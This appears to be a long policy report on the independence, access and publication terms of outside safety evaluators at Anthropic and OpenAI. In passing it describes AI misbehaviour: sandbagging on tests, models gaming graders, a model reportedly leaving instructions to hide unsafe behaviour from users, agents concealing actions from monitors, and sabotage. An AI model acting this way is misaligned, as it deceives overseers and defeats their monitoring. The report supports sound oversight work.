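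An evaluator can prohibit a tie altogether, as METR does with donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A ban is easy to check, and nobody has to guess how much the tie influenced the result. But it shrinks an already small pool of qualified people, and whoever writes it has to decide what it covers. A ban on donations from employees, for instance, does not cover investors or recent former employees.

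A cooling-off period requires people to wait a set time between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. Time weakens loyalties, and a long enough wait makes a job offer less useful as a reward. Waiting does not resolve conflicts from owning shares, which keep their value however long the owner waits. The drawbacks are greatest when the field is moving fast, because much of an ex-employee's usefulness to an evaluator comes from recent knowledge, and someone who left an AI laboratory two years ago may know little about how it works now.

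### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the Forum as a network that Transluce founded and chairs, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency to which METR staff contributed. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, as professional bodies often do. This matters here because a strict rule about past employers would apply to the organisations' own staff.

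The standard includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Its conditions are written as statements that should be true once the work is done. Clause 2.2 reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model is under evaluation. An evaluator owned by OpenAI, for example, could not meet the standard when assessing OpenAI, however much it disclosed.

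Clause 2.4 requires only that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", so an evaluator with a conflict can still meet the standard if it discloses the conflict. A numbered list sets out what to look for. The third point covers shares in the evaluator held by the company's competitors, and the fifth covers staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for" the system provider or its direct competitors. The list also covers shares that an evaluator's spouse or equivalent partner owns directly.

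The general wording of clause 2.4 is broad, but the questions evaluators answer are narrow. The general wording would cover a job that ended last month, which is plainly a potential conflict, but the employment question would not, because someone who left last month does not "simultaneously" work there. People tend to answer only the questions on a form, and most of the loopholes Bak-Coleman found lie in this gap between the clause and the checklist.

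In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum named three early adopters of AEF-1: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models handle mental health; METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report*; and SecureBio, for its working principles. Two of Bak-Coleman's examples of the loopholes come from this list.

### METR's own test

METR's policy relies more on judgement. Its staff should write out the full details of any potential conflict, including how the people concerned contributed, and then imagine publishing them. The conflict is a problem if a reasonable person outside METR would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

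This test is broader than the AEF-1 checklist because it covers conflicts that nobody thought to ask about in advance. A sibling at the company, an old friendship or a job offer all count if they would bother an outsider. However, METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people tend to trust their colleagues. METR could ask a few real outsiders instead. Bak-Coleman, whom METR could fairly call a reasonable unaffiliated person, has read about its ties and trusts it less, though one critic is not a representative sample.

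The promise to disclose remaining conflicts also leaves out any conflict that METR believes it has resolved. If a former OpenAI employee sells all their shares before joining an evaluation of OpenAI, METR might reasonably consider the matter closed and not disclose it, though readers might still want to know. It would be better to disclose both the tie and what METR did about it, so that readers could judge both.

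Transluce's refusal of payment for its OpenAI pilot sets a clear rule about money during the project, but it does not cover money a team member had earned from OpenAI beforehand. OpenAI's own screening could detect such a tie, but OpenAI would have little reason to object to someone who had once worked for it happily.

### Jobs before, during and after an evaluation

Bak-Coleman illustrates the loopholes with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus as much equity as he gave up. He writes a favourable report and accepts. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

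The real examples are much milder. One is METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the evaluator did not work for Anthropic at the time.

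Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, in the section on disclosures about its process. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks when the checklist did not ask about them. But the checklist question is too narrow, because an evaluator with lower standards could have given the same "No" without mentioning the talks.

It is hard to say in which direction the job talks might have biased the result. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding might please investors but alarm people worried about losing control of AI, and Anthropic was trying to reassure both groups, so somebody hoping to join the company would not necessarily have known which answer it preferred. NDTV also reported some disagreement within METR's team, which suggests that no single member decided the conclusion. Even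 so, stepping back from the project once job talks began would have been a simple precaution.

The other two examples concern past work. A contributor to Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion risks, and OpenAI had listed them as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, that former job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Bak-Coleman found both contributors' past work on their own websites, but few readers of a risk report will search the websites of everyone who worked on it.

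The criticism of AEF-1 is right on this point, since other fields routinely ask about competing interests from the recent past. The journal PNAS treats a competing interest as relevant if it existed within the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, has a standard form that asks about the previous 36 months, and about support for the work itself with no time limit.

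A look-back period would take little work if it led only to disclosure. The Forum could ask whether anyone on the evaluation has worked or consulted for the company or its competitors in the past four years, or is discussing a job with them now, and most teams could answer in a few minutes. A cooling-off period of the same length would be a much bigger step because it would exclude many of the people who know how AI companies work. A shorter one, perhaps a year, might make sense if it applied only to whoever has the final say on the conclusions.

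Future jobs need a different rule, since a disclosure form can't record a job offer made after publication. Companies could agree not to hire evaluators for a year after an evaluation ends. This would also hurt the evaluators, who would lose the chance of a well-paid job, and the agreement might need careful legal drafting. It would be easier for evaluators to publish an annual list of staff who had gone to work for companies they had assessed, so that readers could see how often this happens.

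### Control by a competitor, and the Goodfire case

Clause 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar the company's rivals from doing so. As Bak-Coleman points out, Anthropic could control an evaluator that assessed OpenAI, or the reverse, without breaking the clause. Clause 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares the rival held, but would not stop the evaluation. The heart associations treat a tie to a maker of a competing drug or device as relevant, so a panel member with such a tie would lose their vote.

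The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point. It asks that embedded evaluators not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers rivals as well as the company being examined. The Forum could extend AEF-1 to rivals by using the same wording.

Goodfire, the interpretability company now working with OpenAI, is the closest real case. Anthropic took part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman cautions that the announcements do not establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and one investor among several often has none. If Anthropic still holds its stake, that would have to be disclosed in an evaluation under AEF-1.

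A damaging finding about OpenAI might benefit Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors, while a lenient one would please OpenAI, which Goodfire presumably wants to keep working with. These incentives can't be assumed to cancel out, and the second is more worrying. OpenAI has good reason to guard against an assessor that favours Anthropic or leaks OpenAI's secrets, and it knew about the investment, or could easily have found out, when it picked Goodfire. Nobody inside OpenAI has the same reason to guard against an assessor that is too lenient. Goodfire could resolve most of the doubt by publishing whether Anthropic still owns shares, roughly how many, and whether they come with a board seat or any right to information about Goodfire's work.

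### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture has a larger conflict. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Anthropic chose Faculty, an Accenture unit, to test the same technology that Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt.

If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have to explain the finding to the clients they had persuaded to buy Claude. Those clients' reaction would harm Accenture even if Anthropic welcomed the report. No term in the evaluation contract can remove this risk, which is separate from the risk of losing the contract.

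Accenture would probably pass the main test in AEF-1, because Anthropic does not control it, and it could meet clause 2.4 by disclosing the business group. It would not meet the September letter's request that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, because a business group that carries both companies' names is hard to call insignificant. The conditions Anthropic set out in October concern shareholdings and dependence and do not mention joint business. Financial auditors, by contrast, face legal limits on selling other services to the companies they audit.

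There are still reasons to choose Accenture. It can quickly supply many security-minded staff, which few nonprofits can. Almost any consultancy of that size does business with the leading AI companies, so excluding them all would leave the work to a handful of small groups. Faculty also specialises in AI and may take considerable professional pride in its results. These are stronger reasons to use Accenture for some of the testing, such as running large numbers of standard tests where another group can check the results, than to rely on its judgement about whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough.

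Recusal cannot solve the problem, because the whole organisation has the tie, but Accenture could reduce it. Faculty's evaluators could report to someone with no responsibility for selling Claude, and their bonuses could be independent of Accenture's sales. Accenture could also publish how much it earns from work involving Anthropic's products, so that readers could compare this with the value of the evaluation contract. If Accenture earns many times the contract's value from that work, the independence of the evaluation fee hardly matters.

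### Relatives and friends

AEF-1 covers shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse or partner, but its checklist has no question that would cover the sister or the father in Bak-Coleman's story. This gap matters because a sibling who runs the company is as strong a tie as most people have. It is less unusual than the missing look-back period, though. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*, which shows how one US organisation applies the federal rules for health research, also looks at the finances of a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children.

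Transformer's rules for journalists go further in one respect. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may write about its competitors if the reporter discloses the tie in the article. Transformer does not disclose friendships, because a rule requiring people to list their friends would be impossible to enforce and unpleasant to live under.

Friendship is probably the tie that matters most in AI evaluation, because the field is small. Many evaluators and safety researchers at the companies went to the same universities, worked in the same groups and attend the same conferences. Disclosing a friendship will not help much, since readers can do little with that information. A better safeguard is to have more than one group do the work, so that a friendship affecting one report is less likely to affect the other. Rules can still cover the clear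 cases. The Forum could add siblings, parents and adult children to its checklist, and ask about their jobs at the company as well as their shares in it.

### Donors who own shares

Bak-Coleman's broadest criticism concerns indirect financial ties between evaluators and AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support groups that describe themselves as independent evaluators, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold stakes in AI companies without readers being told.

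METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. The announcement does not establish what stake either holds today, and neither gift breaks METR's rule, since neither donor was an Anthropic employee. But readers of METR's reports on Anthropic might reasonably want to know that its supporters have invested in the company.

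Bak-Coleman expected two replies. The first is that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This is only partly convincing. A donor who has given shares to a foundation can no longer get rich from them, but the foundation has more to give away when the price rises, and the evaluators it funds may benefit. The second is that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the companies, which is a good answer where it is true. Bak-Coleman answers that individual motives are beside the point, because the public will judge the structure. If "Cleaner Futures" evaluated BP and Shell with money from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", few people would trust the result.

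The comparison is effective but overlooks an important difference in motive. People usually distrust research funded by oil companies because the companies want a particular answer. METR's donors, who presumably worry about losing control of AI, have less reason to want reassurance. They may hope both that AI is dangerous enough to justify their concern and that their shares do well, and readers cannot tell which hope is stronger.

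Links among evaluators are a less obvious problem. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another AI standards group, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. None of this is improper. But the September letter asked companies to bring in several evaluators so that the evaluators could disagree, and agreement means less between groups that share donors, advisers and friends. A company that wants an independent second opinion should probably choose at least one evaluator from outside this circle, such as a university laboratory or a government institute.

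Evaluators could settle much of the argument about donors by publishing a short table each year. For every donor that provides more than a certain share of the budget, perhaps 5%, the table would show whether the donor has a substantial holding in any company the evaluator assesses. Some donors would object to revealing their investments, and pooled funds would have to ask their own contributors. If a donor wanted privacy, the evaluator could record "declined to say", which would also be useful to readers.

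## What evaluators are allowed to see

An evaluator with no ties to a company can still mislead the public if the company shows it too little. Limited access does the most damage to reassuring findings, because a single lie proves that a model can lie, while finding no lies tells the evaluator only about the sessions it looked at. AI companies mostly want outsiders to confirm that something does not happen, for instance that a model does not sabotage its developers' work, or that training did not teach it to cheat.

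Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in every 10,000 sessions. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage, and could truthfully report that none occurred. If the company holds records of a million real sessions, about 100 of them contain sabotage, and an evaluator who could search those records would have a good chance of finding some. More outside tests would also help, unless the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

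### Six kinds of access

At a minimum, a company can give evaluators the public interface that its customers use. Evaluators can then check how a released product behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon. They can't reliably check what the model is capable of, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of the company's models both with and without safeguards. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed to keep no record of the testers' data. This matters because a company that has seen the test questions could train its next model on them.

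Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. The raw text helps an evaluator judge whether a model that fails a dangerous task is unable to do it or is "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming because it has noticed the test. OpenAI said that some cases of sandbagging or scheming might be visible only in the reasoning. However, the reasoning does not fully explain why a model acts as it does, and a model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. An evaluator who relies on it also needs to know whether the company ever penalised the model for what it wrote there.

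Training checkpoints let an evaluator work out when a behaviour began, and so what probably caused it. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what will please the grader over what the user asked for during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for its outputs (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Nobody could have established that trend from the finished model alone. Checkpoints also help an evaluator confirm that the version they tested resembles the one the company released, which ARC could not do with GPT-4 in 2023.

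An evaluator who can see the training data, including the tasks and the rewards, can check what the company taught the model by accident. For example, the evaluator could find a coding exercise that gave full marks to programs that only fooled the grader. The data could also have shown whether OpenAI kept its verbal promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider would need the training records to find out why.

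Internal documents and messages help evaluators check claims about the company itself, such as whether staff followed their own safety procedure or knew about a flaw before release. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are usually the best evidence because employees did not write them for an evaluator, and chat messages between colleagues are even more candid. Evaluators may also need the code, since the designers of a monitoring system may believe, and write, that it works better than it does. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors,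 according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Staff interviews help evaluators learn which records to ask for. Employees "tell you what you're missing", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can also explain decisions that nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a test. But employees depend on the company and may be mistaken or cautious, so evaluators need to check their answers against records. Evaluators also need to choose whom they interview and speak to them alone. METR asked for private staff interviews in the conditions it proposed to developers in October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

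The value of what evaluators see depends on who picks the sample. A thousand transcripts chosen by the company may show what can go wrong, but not how often. Evaluators also need the means to use what they are given. Before releasing gpt-oss, models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods instead. Over several weeks they recommended changes, and OpenAI made some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. The review was a sensible use of the evaluators' time, though they still had to rely on OpenAI to run the experiments.

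### How much the evaluator takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI auditing ranks audits by four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels for audits that rely less on the company's word. The table applies these levels to an invented example in which a company claims that none of its models sabotaged its code in the past year.

| Level | What the auditor does | How it might check the claim | What it takes on trust |
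|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information | Reads the company's summary of incidents and questions staff | That the summary is accurate and complete |
| AAL-2 | Examines the organisation too, for longer and with much wider access | Draws its own sample from the records of internal use | That the records are genuine and complete |
| AAL-3 | Checks continually and gathers much of the evidence itself | Collects the records directly and plants fake sabotage to see whether the monitors catch it | That the company runs no models outside the systems it has shown |
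| AAL-4 | Checks continually, with methods meant to withstand deliberate deception by the company | Also accounts for the company's computing power, so that a hidden model would show up | Very little beyond its own instruments |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They did not think the two highest levels were feasible yet. A low level does not make an auditor's discovery of a problem, such as sabotage, less credible, so the scale mainly helps readers decide how much to trust an auditor who found none.

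### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to embed evaluators. Six days later Anthropic explained that such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

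OpenAI's next announcements were less specific. On 22 September it said outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It also published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The White House accord's pledge of independent auditors was weaker than Altman's, since an independent evaluator may still see very little. When OpenAI announced its pilots in November, it presented them as supporting the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a retreat.

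"Employee-like" is a loose term because no company shows every employee everything. The most useful comparison is with an employee who does similar work. Anthropic chose its own risk assessors as the standard for comparison. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee "studying similar questions", including training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones.

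### What Anthropic granted

Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it at the time. Accenture, whose work Anthropic had introduced in September as a step towards embedded evaluation, was still at an early stage with more limited access.

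According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gives six METR staff office space, company laptops and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. It also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). This encouragement is probably more valuable than the laptops, because evaluators who can informally ask anyone a question will hear about problems they would not have known to request documents about.

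Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, meaning the design of the neural networks, remain off limits. Each restriction is reasonable but limits what evaluators can learn. Customers have not agreed to let outsiders read their conversations, but without those records METR has to rely on Anthropic's account of how customers misuse the models. A company that shares a privileged document with an outsider can lose the right to keep it out of court. However, companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, so the privileged file may be the most informative one.

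Model architecture is the most awkward thing to withhold from evaluators. Some designs might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading the model's reasoning. An evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not realise that the safeguard was less reliable. Clubic reported that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. This exception is useful, but Anthropic decides when it applies.

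### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. According to ITPro, it offered access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. Each evaluator gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its task needs, and the terms differ considerably.

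Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control. It will assess four claims that OpenAI wants to be able to make:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors had flagged. Apollo also expected to see the rewards models received during reinforcement learning. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risky for security or harmful to its intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

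OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This rule is particularly restrictive because employees with concerns are the ones who might approach an evaluator uninvited.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR can question checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it chooses what to prioritise within the run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

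Transluce has the shortest pilot, at six weeks, and was the most open about its limits, saying that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read selected tests, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That record may become the best public evidence of how OpenAI handles such requests, and it would be good for the other evaluators to keep one too.

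| Evaluator | Length | Scope | Further access and contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing since October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff may share freely outside three excluded categories; Anthropic decides on exceptions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review at a time | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic will consider wider access after the review |
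| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI decides on requests and lists the employees Apollo may talk to |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Ongoing | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without much detail |
| METR at OpenAI | In phases | Misbehaviour in one large training run | METR sets priorities within access agreed with OpenAI |
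| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | OpenAI decides on requests and approves the researchers Transluce may talk to |

On the AAL scale, the work at OpenAI looks like AAL-1 because each evaluator examines a defined part of the company for a limited time. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2 because it covers the organisation's practices and lets evaluators follow up on what they hear. METR still relies on Anthropic to be honest about the systems it runs.

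### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics said the November terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision to voluntarily choose four credible groups, but agreed that the terms did not meet the commitment.

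OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reported. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for frontier models, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that mattered most for the safety claims under examination. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see. The lack of standards explains why terms differ between companies, but not why OpenAI's terms differ from what its chief executive promised.

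In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

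Both descriptions may be accurate, because the company's largest reinforcement learning run is still one part of one model's training. With good access to the run, Apollo could check whether it rewarded subversion, but not whether training in general did, because other stages or other models' training might have. Training records also would not show whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which is the third of the four claims. Checking that would require records of internal use.

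Apollo's work has two stages, and OpenAI may intend to provide those records in the second. If so, it could end much of the dispute by saying now which models and which months of internal use Apollo will see. In a memo, Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful, as long as nobody presented it as a clean result.

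Apollo may also have hoped that publicity would improve its bargaining position, as Chen suspected. It was entitled to try, and outsiders learned about the limits months before any report would have disclosed them. But its position was weak, since it had already agreed to the pilot and OpenAI still controlled access.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Details of a model's design or training can be very valuable to a rival, and an evaluator's staff may work with several rivals at once. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave this concern as its reason for withholding model architecture. Companies also fear that individual evaluators will take what they learned to a competitor, as CNA reported in October. That concern is fair because people in the field change jobs often, though the companies' own employees also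 move to rivals.

Another risk is that criminals or foreign governments could steal a company's secrets from an evaluator with weaker security. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May someone systematically probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. Its openness is reassuring, but the incidents give companies a reason to keep their most valuable files off METR's computers.

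Evaluators can address most of these concerns without accepting less access. They usually start by signing a non-disclosure agreement. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the duty of confidentiality lasted two years for ordinary information and, for trade secrets, as long as they remained secret. Such an agreement deters leaks somewhat because the company can sue, but it cannot prevent them.

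Working on a company's devices helps prevent theft because files that stay on those machines cannot be stolen from the evaluator's network. This largely addresses the concern that METR's near misses raise. The METR and Redwood researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026 had an escort and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. Apollo and Transluce also work on OpenAI's equipment. For evaluators, this is mainly an inconvenience, although they may need permission to bring their own tools. The escort is a bigger drawback because employees may speak less freely when someone from the company is listening.

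Need-to-know rules can restrict information even within an evaluator's own organization. The six METR staff at Anthropic work under binding agreements and do not share the company's information with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, Clubic reported. Anthropic can then talk to the six without worrying that METR's team at OpenAI will learn what it said. But METR's other experts cannot check the Anthropic team's reasoning against the confidential evidence. METR could partly fix this by giving access to one or two senior reviewers who don't work on any other company's models.

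OpenAI's pilot protocols also include cooling-off periods, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These address the risk that an evaluator takes fresh knowledge straight to a rival. A fairly short period may be enough for trade secrets, because technical details go out of date quickly.

Some evaluations might not require either side to reveal its secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores ways to use cryptography and special hardware to protect the company's model while keeping the evaluator's tests from the company. A protected chip, for example, could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. This suits a fixed set of questions, but it would be much less useful to an embedded team, whose next question depends on what it has just read or heard.

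None of these measures requires a list of approved employees. Such a list makes it less likely that someone will mention a secret the evaluator has no reason to hear. But Anthropic has similar secrets, and it lets METR's team talk to staff in general about anything except specified subjects. OpenAI could try the same rule with Apollo, whose staff already work on OpenAI's devices and may discuss confidential matters only with authorised people.

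### Whether six people are enough

Wider access also gives evaluators more to read. When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team reading all the risk reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

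Rough arithmetic supports Krell. Six people working full time for four months, as Apollo's team will at OpenAI, work about 4,000 hours in total. At ten minutes per transcript, they could read about 24,000 transcripts if they did nothing else. A company whose agents work around the clock could easily produce more than that in a day.

Evaluators can make the task more manageable by reading a random sample of transcripts, provided they draw it themselves. If they read 3,000 and find no sabotage, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one session in 1,000. Six people could do this in a few weeks. But if the company runs ten million sessions a year, up to 10,000 of them could still contain sabotage. A sample of this size can therefore rule out common misbehaviour but not the rare, serious kind that worries people most. Evaluators could use AI to search the remaining transcripts,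 though the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that such help can be unreliable.

Small teams are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. METR and Redwood had only two researchers at OpenAI for three weeks, but they found several weaknesses in its monitoring. Krell made a similar point from experience with security audits of large organisations, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. Krell preferred the METR arrangement to nothing, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

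More staff would help, and so would narrower claims. Six people have a reasonable chance of checking whether one training run rewarded cheating, or whether one monitoring system works as its designers say, but they are unlikely to establish that a whole company is safe. If they publish how many transcripts they read, who chose the transcripts and which teams they did not examine, readers can judge how much of the company a favourable report covers.

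## Company review before publication

Evaluators nearly always show the company a draft before publishing. The company can correct mistakes made by people who have known its system for only a few weeks, and it can flag details that would expose a customer's data or reveal a weak safeguard to attackers. But it also gets a chance to soften findings it dislikes, and readers of the published report usually can't tell which changes fixed errors and which softened findings.

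### Four rights over a draft

Besides the rights to approve a report and redact parts of it, a company may have the right to comment on the draft and the right to delay publication for a time. The evaluator decides what to do with the comments.

| Right | Proper use | How the company could shape the message | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Correcting errors and adding context | Pressing for gentler wording from an evaluator who hopes to return | The evaluator |
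| Redact | Protecting secrets, customers and security | Removing the evidence that makes a conclusion convincing | The company on the removed information, the evaluator on the rest |
| Delay | Fixing a flaw before attackers read about it | Holding a report until a product launch has passed | The evaluator, but late |
| Approve | Stopping a dangerous disclosure that nobody foresaw | Refusing until the conclusion changes | The company |

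The limits on a company's right to review a report matter more than what the right is called. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to redact "non-public information" is close to a right to approve the report. Delaying publication with no end date has the same effect as refusing it.

A company's power to approve reports can also distort the public record, even when every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator finishes ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and the companies block two of those three. Readers then see eight reports, one of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 30% to about 13%. When a company only redacts a report, readers still see the rest of it, and perhaps a note that something is missing.

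### From draft to publication

The evaluator begins by sending the company a draft. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the four participating companies a non-final copy one week before the planned publication date, to notify them and not to ask for approval. Setting the date in advance stops the review from dragging on. The evaluator also needs to protect the draft, since a leak would cause the harm that redaction is meant to prevent. METR (2026) described some of its precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which model it is, and they keep each evaluation's code where only the people working on it can open it.

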